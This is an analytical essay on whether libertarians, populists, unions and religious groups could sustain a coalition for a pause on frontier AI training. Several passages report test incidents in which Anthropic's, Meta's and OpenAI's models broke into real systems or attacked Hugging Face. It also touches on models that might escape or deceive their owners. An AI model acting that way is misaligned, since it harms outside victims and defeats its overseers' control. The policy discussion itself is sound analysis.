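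The administration has already given Cato some evidence. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) mentions both a temporary ban on one of Anthropic's more advanced models and the Pentagon's attempts to label the company's models a security risk. Liron Shapira, a pause advocate who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, welcomed the ban because it proved that a government can stop a model, though he called the rationale "boneheaded". A libertarian could take the ban as a warning, because an administration at odds with a company had shut off its product for what even a supporter of the ban considered a bad reason.

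A pause would also give up some of AI's benefits. In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026) responds to a letter in which Sanders cited AI-designed viruses as a danger, and points out that these viruses kill drug-resistant bacteria. He also argues that attackers can make up for a weaker model with more labour, so defenders need the best models to stay ahead, and a pause would let attackers catch up. This security argument is better than his list of other losses, which includes help for small farmers and quicker pothole repairs, because people could keep using today's systems for those during a pause on frontier training.

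Londoño blames human error for the incidents in which Anthropic's and Meta's models broke into real systems, because testers had mistakenly given the models internet access. He concedes that OpenAI's case, in which agents being tested attacked the AI company Hugging Face, was a more serious loss of control. But human error is a poor excuse under libertarian principles, since a factory owner who carelessly poisons his neighbour's well still owes damages.

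Other opponents trust companies to learn as they go. Koopman and Frazier (2026), of the pro-technology Abundance Institute, argue that people understand a technology only "by building and deploying it", and that the predictions behind calls for a pause have failed six times. Dean Ball, formerly of the free-market Mercatus Center, said in a debate on Shapira's podcast that he doubted any leading company would release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. He may be right about releases, but a company can also harm outsiders with a model it has not released, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

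### The argument from imposed risk

The libertarian case for a halt starts from the rule that nobody may harm other people or take their property without their consent. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, imagines a factory whose lead dust threatens a neighbour's child. The owner may not fill other people's air with lead unless he pays for the damage. Soares thinks AI companies are in the same position, because they risk everyone's lives, keep the gains if things go well, and could never cover the losses if they go badly. He calls this an indirect form of "probabilistic theft". If he is right, libertarians who give the state the job of protecting people and their property can support a state that stops these companies.

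The argument doesn't cover all the harms that the other allies want to prevent. One of Soares's readers described a future in which AIs take every job and outbid people for every resource without breaking any contracts. By that reader's account of libertarianism, no one would have been wronged. A libertarian who supports a halt because they fear extinction can therefore reject the unions' reasons for one.

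A libertarian case for an enforced halt has to account for the fact that everyone imposes some risk on others, including drivers and airlines whose planes fly over houses. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski has criticised the libertarian rule against aggression for treating risk as all-or-nothing, because it does not specify how large a risk must be to count as aggression.

### What Nozick's argument would allow

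Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known philosophical defence of a minimal state. In it, Nozick asks when a community may forbid an action that might violate someone's rights, and when it must allow the action as long as the actor compensates any victims.

Nozick gives several reasons for not letting people act without consent and pay compensation afterwards. Someone who could have asked for consent but didn't avoids bargaining and keeps all the gains. Some acts also frighten many people, and compensating the victims does nothing for those who were afraid but escaped harm. Finally, no payment is enough for some injuries, such as death, so a rule that allows harm in return for compensation cannot cover them.

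Human extinction meets all of these conditions. The companies have not asked for consent, many people are afraid, and nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. On this reasoning, a serious risk of extinction justifies a ban, and neither compensation nor liability is an adequate substitute.

But Nozick admits that the natural-rights tradition has no principled way to say how much risk of harm is acceptable. If any risk justified a ban, the state could forbid almost everything. His argument supports a ban only if the risk is substantial, and libertarians disagree about whether it is. They also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, a response to the 2023 letter, complained that developers would need nearly perfect foresight to show that their systems were safe.

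In a later passage on preemptive attack, Nozick suggests that the state may not forbid an act that is harmless unless someone later makes a separate decision to do wrong. Training a model that a terrorist might misuse looks like such an act, but training one that might escape and attack people does not, because the harm would require no further human decision. Nozick's argument therefore gives more support to a halt based on the risk of losing control than to one based on the risk of misuse.

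He also argues that a community must sometimes compensate the people it restrains. If it forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, it must compensate them for the disadvantage, because driving is an ordinary part of life. It owes nothing to someone it stops from playing Russian roulette on strangers, or to a manufacturer it stops from using an unusually dangerous process. Frontier training is closer to the dangerous process, so the state would probably owe the laboratories nothing. It might well owe something to a small firm or a hobbyist if the ban reached their computers.

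### Libertarian-leaning supporters of a halt

Soares wants states to enforce a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development until people know how to build these systems safely. He would prefer a voluntary arrangement in which companies paid for the risk or stopped, but he does not expect one. He spent years on technical research partly because he had little faith in governments, and he turned to them as a last resort when the research made too little progress.

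Libertarians who agree with him don't have to think any better of regulators. Alexander says regulation fails predictably, usually by stopping good things along with bad ones. That is a serious fault in an agency that approves medicines, but someone who expects the next product to kill everyone may accept it.

These writers might still give the state broad powers. In a 2025 book, Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested making it illegal to hold more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, the number in a single standard server, without international monitoring. Many university departments would exceed that limit, and it would confirm much of what Thierer fears.

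### What libertarian-leaning Republicans have done

Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky has opposed a measure far milder than a pause. On 16 September 2026, his fellow Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass a bill requiring AI companies to be able to switch off a system that went wrong. *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that Paul blocked it. Kennedy had said that the bill "doesn't put government in charge in any way", but Paul told reporters afterwards that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor, according to *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (RedState, 2026). He was objecting to the haste as well as the regulation, so he might treat a bill that had been through committee differently, but he still seems unlikely to vote for a halt.

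Yet Paul was among the 99 senators who voted in 2025 to remove the ban on state AI laws. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) attributes the failure of such bans to a bipartisan defence of state authority. Paul's two positions are compatible, since a senator may want Washington to leave both states and companies alone.

Representative Chip Roy of Texas has shown more interest. He spoke at the same Washington assembly as Sanders and Bannon. *Chip Roy disagrees with Trump over how to manage future of AI* (Knox, 2026) reports that he wants Congress rather than the president to lead AI regulation. But an opponent of a pause could hold the same view about which branch should make the rules.

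Past votes are weak evidence of which members would support a halt. In May 2025 Roy voted for the House budget bill that contained the ban on state AI laws, and Thomas Massie of Kentucky voted against it. The bill was mainly about taxes and spending, and Massie's chief objection was the national debt, so his vote is not evidence that he supports regulating AI, let alone halting it. Roy will not be in the new House in any case, because he gave up his seat to run for Texas attorney general.

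### Could a narrower design satisfy both sides?

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its system does even if it took reasonable care, and no official decides in advance what it may build. This would suit the Hugging Face attack, which had an identifiable victim and a company able to pay, but it cannot cover a disaster larger than the company's assets. In 2023 the economist Robin Hanson proposed charging extra for smaller harms that resemble the early stages of a larger one. Courts would multiply the damages by a fixed factor for each warning sign, such as an AI that improves itself or deceives its owners. If the factor were three and a case showed four signs, $10 million of harm would cost the company about $810 million. The extra damages would deter companies only if smaller disasters came before the large one.

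Compulsory insurance would make companies pay sooner. Soares wants the premiums to go directly to everyone at risk, since a payout after extinction would be useless. One reader estimated the premiums at about $100 billion a year, using forecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse by 2100 and valuing the world at twenty years of its economic output. By the same method, a 10 per cent chance would cost about $2.6 trillion a year, more than any company earns. Whoever sets the probability therefore decides whether development continues, and another reader objected that this would give lawmakers the discretion that libertarians want to deny them. Soares replied that he was stating a principle and had no particular policy in mind. Private insurers could still cover smaller risks, but they would want a limit on their liability. The public would then cover losses above that limit, as it has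 with nuclear accidents since Congress capped operators' liability in 1957.

A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress renews it, directly addresses the fear of permanent controls. *Before Leviathan Wakes*, by Ball, compares regulation to brush that builds up in a forest until someone burns it off. A sunset clause would schedule that removal in advance. The pause that Sanders and Casar propose in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would instead last until a new federal regulator was running and had established clear rules, so a president could prolong it by leaving the agency without staff.

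Congress can also renew a law out of habit. It extended Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Supporters of a halt worry instead that companies could wait for the expiry date while chips improved. Alexander warns that AI might then advance in one dangerous jump. Supporters would also have to win the same votes in Congress again to renew the pause.

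A high computing threshold would restrict the fewest people. According to Landes, the Sanders and Casar bill would pause systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. One of the leading AI chips of 2023, performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need nearly 800 years to perform that many. Ordinary users would never face inspection, but every leading laboratory would have to stop, since outside estimates put even GPT-4 at about twice the threshold.

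*Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes banning superintelligence itself and treating chips and current AI systems separately, because they have many other uses. That leaves libertarians less to object to, but a government would still have to monitor chips to catch a banned project before it succeeded.

Any fixed threshold also protects less as training methods improve. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was falling by a factor of almost three each year. If it fell by a factor of three a year for five years, a model that now takes 10^25 operations would take about 4 × 10^22, and forty of those 2023 chips could train it in about a month. A halt would probably slow such improvements without ending them. A libertarian could accept a high threshold for a year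 or two, but a prohibition lasting decades would need a much lower one, which would subject small firms and home users to inspections that the original law had spared them.

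## What makes opposed groups join forces, and what makes them leave?

A libertarian who would accept a two-year pause and a Christian who thinks superintelligence is idolatry could back the same bill. They would split when it came up for renewal, and perhaps much sooner. Political theorists have tried to explain why people with so little in common act together, and sociologists have studied movements that attempted it. Their work suggests that signing a statement poorly predicts what allies will do once membership requires them to give something up.

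### Agreement without shared reasons

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), and later in *Political Liberalism*, the philosopher John Rawls argued that a free society can remain stable even when its citizens hold incompatible religious and moral beliefs, because they can endorse the same principles of justice without agreeing on the reasons for them. For example, a Baptist may defend freedom of worship because she believes God does not value forced faith, while an atheist may defend it because he thinks the state should not interfere with anyone's beliefs.

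Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, an arrangement like a treaty between hostile states. Each state keeps the treaty only while breaking it would hurt its own interests, so a shift in power can end it. People in an overlapping consensus believe in what they agreed to, so they keep to it even if their own side grows stronger.

Rawls was writing about the basic rules of a society, and a pause is a single policy, but his distinction still separates two kinds of supporter. Joe Allen's religious objection to superintelligence doesn't depend on who is president. A Democrat who backs a halt mainly because Trump opposes it would lose that reason once a Democrat held the White House. Van Dyke and Amos (2017), in *Social movement coalitions*, a review of sociological research, describe an antiwar coalition that broke up when many Democrats, who had blamed the war on Republican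 leaders, stopped protesting after their own party won the presidency.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a more modest kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). Judges who disagree about what free speech is for can still agree that a particular protester should go free, without resolving the larger question or giving up their deep commitments. Sunstein also described the reverse, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires, as with many constitutional principles.

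The signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence set aside their reasons, as Sunstein's judges do, but they also left out the particulars. A bill that banned training runs above a stated amount of computation until January 2029 would be much closer to the kind of agreement the judges reach, but the signatories have not yet shown that they could agree on such a bill.

Opposed groups that call for a pause may not be a coalition. Humphreys (2008), in *Coalitions*, notes that people may act together simply because they want the same thing. He discusses a stricter test that the political scientist Keith Krehbiel proposed for parties, which is whether members vote against their own preferences to serve the group's goals. Signing a statement they already agree with does not meet that test. A union that supported a pause without job protections would meet it, and so would a populist who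 accepted foreign inspectors.

### Free riders and unwanted partners

People who share a goal may still do nothing to achieve it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a campaign wins something that everyone enjoys, such as clean air, people benefit whether or not they helped, and in a large group one person's help makes little difference. Each person therefore has a reason to free-ride, or let others do the work. Olson concluded that large groups rarely organise unless they can compel their members to contribute or offer them something that outsiders don't get. Small groups do better, because one member may gain enough to justify doing all the work alone.

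A pause would protect a Baptist congregation even if its pastor never shared a platform with Bernie Sanders, so campaigners have to offer their allies some private benefit too, such as press attention, donations or a hand in writing the bill. The AI industry, by contrast, has a few large companies and investors with a lot of money at stake, so Olson would have expected it to organise more easily. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's gifts of $25 million each fit that expectation.

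In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), the political scientist William Riker argued that politicians gather only as many partners as they need to win, because every extra partner takes a share of the spoils. Suppose three parties hold 45, 30 and 25 of a chamber's 100 seats, and the winners divide the spoils in proportion to their seats. Any two parties make a majority. The party with 30 seats would get 40 per cent of the spoils by joining the largest party but about 55 per cent by joining the smallest. The smallest party would also get more by joining the party with 30 seats than by joining the largest, so the two of them join and shut out the largest.

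Riker derived this from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. His derivation requires a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and players who are rational, know everything relevant and can reward one another for support. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for a "Genuine Science of Politics"*, found the reports that two game theorists wrote on Riker's manuscript. Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of the field, advised one publisher to reject it. Martin Shubik recommended it to another but criticised Riker's reliance on zero-sum games. He thought it mattered more that politicians keep dealing with one another with no fixed end.

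The political theorist Russell Hardin wrote in *Hollow Victory* (1976) that roll-call votes in the House "overwhelmingly" violate Riker's principle, and he doubted that it applies to large bodies at all. Safety from extinction also differs from the prizes in Riker's theory because it doesn't shrink as more people share it.

Credit, donations and influence over a bill's wording do shrink when more groups share them, so Riker's reasoning has some force there. In the House that convenes in January 2027, Democrats can pass a bill without Republican partners, who would want changes to the text, but they cannot override a veto without Republican help. Democratic leaders can therefore do without populist conservatives if they only want a vote to campaign on, but they need them to enact a law while Trump is president.

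### What researchers have found in real movements

Van Dyke and Amos name five things that help coalitions form: personal ties between groups, suitable organisation, compatible beliefs, the political environment and resources. A threat can make up for some differences of belief. They report that *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement* (Staggenborg, 1986) found American abortion-rights groups joining forces when they faced a danger, such as cuts to public funding of abortions, or saw an opportunity. Supporters also gave more at such times, so the groups had less need to compete for money. When money was short, each group tended to put its own interests first. Staggenborg studied a single movement whose members all wanted abortion to be legal, so her findings are a better guide to rivals within a cause than to opponents.

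Success can weaken a movement too. *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* argues that abortion-rights groups stayed active after their Supreme Court victory because their opponents' attacks kept giving them work to do. The AI industry may likewise keep its critics active whenever it asks Congress to preempt state laws. A year without serious AI incidents would make them less active.

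Groups need more than common interests to join forces. *Coalitions of Contention* (Levi and Murphy, 2006) compares successful and failed attempts to form alliances among the groups that protested against the World Trade Organization in Seattle in 1999. Groups that shared interests and described the problem in the same way still did not always join. Their representatives also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources, and to convince one another that they would keep their promises and settle the disputes that would follow.

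Levi and Murphy explain event coalitions, which groups form for a particular protest, rather than enduring coalitions, in which groups cooperate over a long period. The Washington assembly where Sanders and Bannon spoke was a single event, but a campaign to pass a pause and then defend it would last for years. Levi and Murphy's evidence comes from one week of protest in one city, so it cannot show what would hold such a campaign together.

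Van Dyke and Amos conclude that loose, occasional alliances can survive large differences, while groups that meet often and plan together need to share more beliefs. Having different reasons can even help a loose alliance. They cite research on the late nineteenth-century campaign for pure food, in which farmers, temperance activists and consumers reached more people because each group had its own case against adulteration. But Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), also a survey of research, suggests that alliances of convenience suit quick mobilisation better than long-term coordination. Differences among supporters of a pause may therefore matter most when they move from a one-sentence statement to a bill, since drafting it would require them to meet every week.

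Most of the groups in this research were fairly close to one another politically. In *Rethinking Coalitions*, Whittier looks at opponents who share a single goal, and she prefers to call them "collaborative adversarial movements" rather than coalitions. She notes that in an earlier comparison of many case studies, by McCammon and Van Dyke, even a threat did not produce coalitions between groups with substantially different ideologies. Opponents sometimes cooperate, but on narrow matters and often in secret, because their own side may accuse them of working with the enemy.

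Whittier considers these relationships inherently unstable. The stronger partner usually gets more of what it wants, and the two may go back to fighting once the issue fades or one of them wins its preferred solution. An issue that stays unresolved for a long time can keep them together. Her evidence comes from one case, the feminist and conservative campaigns against pornography in the 1980s, which she studied through congressional hearings, court briefs and activists' papers. Both sides wanted to eliminate pornography but disagreed about which laws to use, much as Sanders and Bannon disagree about remedies for AI.

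This evidence is also limited because Van Dyke and Amos mostly survey studies of single cases. They found few studies of how a coalition's structure affects its survival or success, and surprisingly few of coalitions on the right. Evangelicals and populist conservatives may not behave like the feminists, trade unionists and environmentalists covered by most of the literature.

### A model of staying and leaving

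A simple calculation brings these ideas together. A group stays in an alliance as long as

**(rise in the chance of success from its joining) × (value of success) > cost of belonging**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a conservative group raises the chance of a pause by 5 percentage points by joining a coalition, and that it values a pause at 100. Membership is then worth 5 to the group. The drawbacks, which are angry donors, staff time and lost friends in its party, amount to 3, so it stays. Then its allies add a clause to their bill that lets international inspectors into American data centres, and having to defend the clause adds another 3 to the drawbacks. They now total 6, so the group leaves, although it wants a pause as much as before.

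A group that leaves would still benefit from a pause if the others won one, which is Olson's point about free riders. The calculation therefore counts only how much the group raises the chance of success by staying.

When allies are more effective together than apart, one group's exit can cause another's, because each remaining group then contributes less. Suppose the conservatives are allied with unions, churches and campaigners who fear extinction. The unions and churches each value a pause at 100, and the campaigners value it at 1,000. The unions give up 4.5 to take part, and the other two groups give up 3 each. The table shows what happens after the allies add the clause on inspectors.

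| Groups in the alliance | Chance of a pause | What each group adds | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12% | 5 points | Conservatives (gain 5, cost 6) |
| 3 | 7% | 4 points | Unions (gain 4, cost 4.5) |
| 2 | 3% | 2 points | Churches (gain 2, cost 3) |
| 1 | 1% | 1 point | Nobody (campaigners gain 10, cost 3) |

The unions and churches, which had no objection to inspectors, left because the conservatives had gone and the campaign no longer seemed worth the effort. Staying would probably also become harder, since a church that remained would be in an alliance that looked left-wing to its members. The damage can also outlast the campaign. *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* examines a split between two large antiwar coalitions and finds that such a break weakens the ties between former partners.

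The conservatives in this example consider only their own direct effect. If they foresaw the whole collapse, from 12 per cent to 1, they would value their membership at 11 and accept a loss of 6. Leaders who know how much the others depend on them may therefore stay together despite a clause that would otherwise split them, provided that each trusts the rest to stay.

One group's exit can give another more reason to stay, rather than prompting it to leave too. If two religious bodies influence the same legislators, for example, the loss of one makes the other more valuable to the coalition.

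The campaigners stay in the alliance longest because a pause is worth so much to them. When each group adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success, the campaigners would accept a loss of up to 50, and the unions only 5. The campaigners would also settle for a much weaker law. Alone, they have a 1 per cent chance of a pause worth 1,000 to them, which is worth 10 on average. A 12 per cent chance of a law worth only 84 would be slightly better, if their losses stayed the same.

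Campaigners who fear extinction should therefore be willing to concede a lot, including clauses they dislike on jobs or states' rights. But they cannot concede the halt itself, because a law that let the dangerous training continue would be worthless to them, however likely it was to pass. A union that fears job loss has less at stake and can protect its members in other ways, such as collective bargaining, so it can leave the coalition. Its leaders know that the campaigners cannot, and may demand more as a result.

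The model explains how an alliance can break up even though every member still wants what the alliance was formed to achieve. But leaders don't make decisions with a formula like this, and a group can't measure how much it raises the chance of success. People also often stay in a cause out of conviction or loyalty, even when the sacrifice outweighs any effect they are likely to have.

### Blocking a law and passing one

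An enacting coalition has to agree on a measure and then get it past everyone who could stop it, while a blocking coalition only has to stop one. A bill in Congress can fail in committee, on the House floor or in the Senate, or the president can veto it. If its supporters had a 70 per cent chance of success at each of these four stages, and the results were independent, they would have only a 24 per cent chance of getting it through all four.

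If Trump vetoed a pause, its opponents could block an override with 34 senators or 146 representatives, just over a third of either house. Sometimes opponents need even fewer votes. Rand Paul alone stopped John Kennedy from passing his kill-switch bill without a full debate.

Groups can block a measure together without agreeing on an alternative. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws, and that one vote satisfied conservatives who worried about children, states' rights or technology billionaires. To write a national AI law together, they would have had to decide which of these concerns came first and how much power to give Washington. The vote is therefore good evidence that opposed groups can block a measure together, but little evidence about whether the same groups could enact a pause.

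Companies may train frontier models unless a law forbids it, so supporters of a pause have to get a law passed, while the industry only has to block it. The word "halt" can obscure this difference, because halting something sounds like blocking it. People who live near a proposed data centre are in a better position, because its owner usually needs local permission to build and residents can press officials to refuse.

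If a pause became law, the industry would have to find the votes to repeal it, while the allies would only have to block repeal, which they could do even if they no longer agreed on anything else. A sunset clause is the provision most likely to win over libertarians, but it would remove that advantage. The alliance would have to repeat its hardest task, passing the pause, to keep it from lapsing.

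### Conditions for a durable alliance

In *Designing Resilient Coalitions*, Zack, Smithson-Stanley and colleagues trace resilience to qualities such as commitment and trust, which outsiders can rarely observe directly. The conditions below concern groups' visible actions, so they can be checked against past alliances as well as this one. They are inferences from the theories and studies above, and an alliance that lasted for years without meeting one of them would be evidence that the condition is unnecessary.

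1. **The danger stays visible to every partner.** The groups keep working together through a quiet year or a change of government.
2. **The partners agree on particulars.** They endorse the same text, including who enforces it, what it covers and when it ends. A blocking coalition can do without this.
3. **Leaders deliver what they promise.** The votes, money or members they offered actually arrive.
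4. **Somebody gives something up.** At least one partner supports a provision that it would have rejected on its own.
5. **Belonging stays affordable.** The alliance keeps out of its members' other quarrels, and leaders who join it keep their followers when their own side attacks them.
6. **No partner can get what it wants alone.** None of them drops the others after gaining power or receiving a better offer.
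7. **The allies can defend what they win.** Either the law stays in force until somebody repeals it, or they can gather the votes for each renewal.

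## How do leaders who distrust each other coordinate?

In December 2024 Steve Bannon told thousands of Trump supporters in Phoenix that bipartisanship was the "cancer" of the political class, according to AP's *The new right gathers to celebrate Trump* (2024). He also called for the removal of Mike Johnson, whom the crowd had jeered for his willingness to deal with Democrats. Twenty-one months later Bannon followed Bernie Sanders onto a Washington stage, and anyone who wanted to embarrass him could replay the Phoenix speech.

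The political scientist Robert Putnam described this kind of difficulty for heads of government in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). They negotiate at two tables. At one they bargain with foreign leaders, and at the other with the legislators, parties and interest groups at home who must approve the result. Putnam called the set of agreements that a leader's own side would accept the leader's "win-set". Two leaders can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

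A negotiator with a small win-set can gain concessions by truthfully saying that the people at home would reject a deal that gave up more. If both leaders are in that position, there may be no deal that both sides would accept. Putnam also distinguished breaking a promise on purpose from involuntary defection, in which a leader means to keep a promise but cannot get it approved. The partner loses the deal either way and may not be able to tell which happened.

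Most movement leaders also lack a formal vote in which their followers can accept or reject an agreement. A president learns from the Senate whether a treaty is acceptable, but Bannon's listeners never vote on what he signs, so he finds out he has gone too far when they stop listening.

### Why a willing leader may still stay out

Suppose a conservative leader and a progressive leader want to issue a joint call for a pause. The numbers in the table are invented. The first figure in each cell is the conservative's payoff, and the second is the progressive's.

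| | Progressive signs | Progressive stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Conservative signs** | 4, 4 | −2, 1 |
| **Conservative stays out** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

Both do best if both sign. A leader who signs alone gets nothing for it and has to face angry followers. This is an assurance game, in which each party wants to cooperate but only if it expects the other to do so. If the conservative puts the chance that the progressive will sign at *p*, he should sign when

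**4*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 1, which means *p* > 1/2**

If the backlash for signing alone is worse, say −5, the condition becomes 4*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 1, and *p* has to exceed two-thirds. A conservative who thought the progressive was 60 per cent likely to sign would sign in the first case but not in the second, although he wants a pause equally in both. The progressive makes the same calculation about him, and she knows that he is making one about her. Both may therefore refuse, even though both would gain if they signed together.

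A conditional signature, which counts only if the other leader signs too, would solve this. A leader who signs conditionally gets at least 1, the same as staying out, so signing is worthwhile if there is any chance that the other will sign. A convener can offer something similar by collecting names in private and publishing them all on the same day.

Leaders can also reduce the backlash. The political scientists David Dagan and Steven Teles, in *Prison Break* (2016), their book on American conservatives who came to support criminal justice reform, emphasise vouching, in which a trusted insider tells a group that a position is compatible with its identity. Most people have no time to study a policy, but they notice whether people like them support it. If vouching reduced the penalty for signing alone from −5 to 0, the conservative would need only a 25 per cent chance that the progressive would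 sign. Joe Allen, Bannon's longtime colleague on *War Room*, described the same process to Woolf: "People look to politicians for social proof, for signaling." Trump signals that the technology executives are on the right side, and Allen thought Republicans such as Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Marjorie Taylor Greene gave voters permission to be suspicious of them.

The game makes cooperation look easier than it is, because it treats the other leader's signature only as protection. For Bannon, Sanders's signature may itself cause the backlash. If that lowers the value of signing together from 4 to 2, a leader who risks −2 by signing alone needs to be more than 75 per cent sure that the other will sign. If it lowers the value to 1, even certainty is not enough to make signing worthwhile.

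A leader may also prefer to let the other do the work. If the leader prefers staying out while the other signs to having both sign, because that brings the pause without the trouble, then signing is never the better choice, however much the two trust each other. Vouching would not change this. The leader would need some private benefit from taking part, as Mancur Olson argued.

### The fight over state laws

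The allies hardly trusted each other when they won their first victory, against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House had passed the ban as part of Trump's budget bill in 2025 before most of the ban's opponents noticed it. Greene voted for the bill and later said she had not known it contained the ban. Woolf lists Sanders and his fellow senator Ed Markey, union leaders, very religious conservatives, and Bannon among those who then objected.

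Senate Republicans had enough votes to pass the budget bill without Democrats, so the objections from the right mattered most. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin broke with their party over the ban. Ted Cruz tried to save it by agreeing with Blackburn to cut it to five years and add some exemptions. Bannon and others complained angrily to Blackburn's office, and the compromise collapsed. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in proposing to remove the ban.

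The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, but that figure exaggerates the opposition to it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan group, told Woolf that everyone had realised by then that "the votes weren't there". Even Cruz voted to remove the ban once he had lost.

None of the leaders had to sign anything with an opponent. Sanders could attack the ban as a gift to corporations, and Greene could attack it as a violation of states' rights, so both looked loyal to their own side. A conservative would have risked little by opposing the ban alone, so it hardly mattered what progressives did. The fight showed progressives that Bannon, a possible ally, could wreck a deal between two Republican senators, but it gave neither side practice in bargaining with the other. The industry also learned from the fight, and by the end of August technology companies and investors had pledged $200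 million to two political committees for the midterm elections.

### The closed meeting in New Orleans

Bannon and Susan Rice had both signed the Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement in October 2025. In January 2026 the institute brought people from their two sides together in person. Max Tegmark sent the invitations, and Allen had attended an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen 2026, The Verge) reports that about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans and that none of them knew who else was coming until they walked in. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it or who was there, so they could explore an agreement without their own side finding out.

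Nguyen dates the meeting to early January, but the organiser's event page, Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), gives 26 to 28 January and is more likely to be right. The extract from her article that one signatory posted, Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), repeats her date, so it is not independent evidence.

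That page also lists about a hundred people, including a dozen of the institute's staff and several employees of a studio that helped run the event. Others work for the Heritage Foundation and the journal *American Affairs* on the right, and for the Progressive Democrats of America and the American Civil Liberties Union on the left. The list also includes the Latter-day Saints' head of AI governance, a rabbi, an assistant pastor, and parents whose children died after using chatbots or social media. PauseAI US and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which want development to stop, also sent people.

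The guests were less evenly balanced than this suggests, since nonprofits that work on AI or technology supplied far more of them than any other kind of organisation. Only a handful came from plainly conservative bodies, and one came from a trade-union body, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. The list has no elected politicians, and many of the guests were policy staff, who could discuss a text but could not commit their organisations to it. One advantage of sending staff is that they can find out what the other side will accept before their leaders sign anything. Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped to draft the text.

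The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California had included representatives of Google and Apple, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed the 23 principles that came out of it. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures Program, told Nguyen the exclusion was deliberate. She had seen corporate interests take over other meetings because of their size and money. Keeping the companies out probably also made it easier for the guests to trust one another, because most of them shared a distrust of the companies.

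Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, began by telling the guests that 95 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans want AI to be regulated, according to G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human*. The figure was useful reassurance for leaders worried about their followers, though people who want regulation may want different kinds. The institute wrote the preamble and asked the guests about the principles. Allen was surprised by how quickly they agreed on principles such as that companies should not exploit children's emotional attachment for profit and that AI should not become a legal person.

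Even the least popular principle had the approval of 94 per cent of the 90 people present, which leaves about five dissenters. The institute had chosen the guests, which makes the figure less impressive. Different people may also have dissented from different principles. With more than 30 principles and up to five dissenters on each, everyone could have objected to at least one.

### A text with room for reservations

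The institute published the result on 4 March 2026 as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. So far, 908 individuals and 313 organisations have signed it. The organisations include the teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The individuals include Bannon, Glenn Beck and the veteran left-wing campaigner Ralph Nader.

The Declaration has 33 principles under five headings. Early reports gave a different number, and Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) counted 34. The difference probably comes from a repeated paragraph in the draft on the New Orleans event page. That draft lists "Capability Honesty", which requires companies to describe their systems truthfully, under both the first and last headings, for a total of 34. The published text lists it only once.

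Nearly all the principles are stated without reasons. A Christian may reject legal personhood for AI because only humans bear God's image, and a lawyer may reject it because a company could blame its own software for the harm it causes. Both can sign, just as the judges Cass Sunstein describes can agree on how to decide a case without settling the theory behind it. The list is also long enough to give each leader something to show followers. Unions get a demand for democratic support before AI transforms work, churches get protection for religious practice, and conservatives who dislike subsidies get a ban on bailouts for AI companies.

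The groups did not have to give anything up to agree on the Declaration, as they would in most negotiations, because it adds one group's demands to another's. Its wording also leaves the difficult choices open. Under "Shared Prosperity", the benefits of AI should be shared broadly, which could mean public ownership or merely cheaper products. The principle on oversight calls for "genuine authority" to prohibit dangerous systems but does not specify who would have it.

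As a further safeguard, signatories of the New Orleans draft would "agree with the spirit" of the principles, so a leader whose followers disliked a principle could say she had never endorsed its exact words. The published text goes straight from the preamble to the principles, without that phrase. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute kept it in its supplemental statement, alongside the unions' own demands. Governments do something similar when they join a treaty with reservations about particular articles.

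Letting groups sign with reservations brings in more partners but makes it harder to know what they have agreed to. The Future of Life Institute first told reporters that the AFL-CIO itself had signed. The Verge later published a correction explaining that the signatory was the Tech Institute, a separate entity. A legislator would care about the difference, since the AFL-CIO speaks for dozens of unions and the Tech Institute does not. It is also debatable whether a group that supports the spirit of a text and restates it in its own words should count as a signatory.

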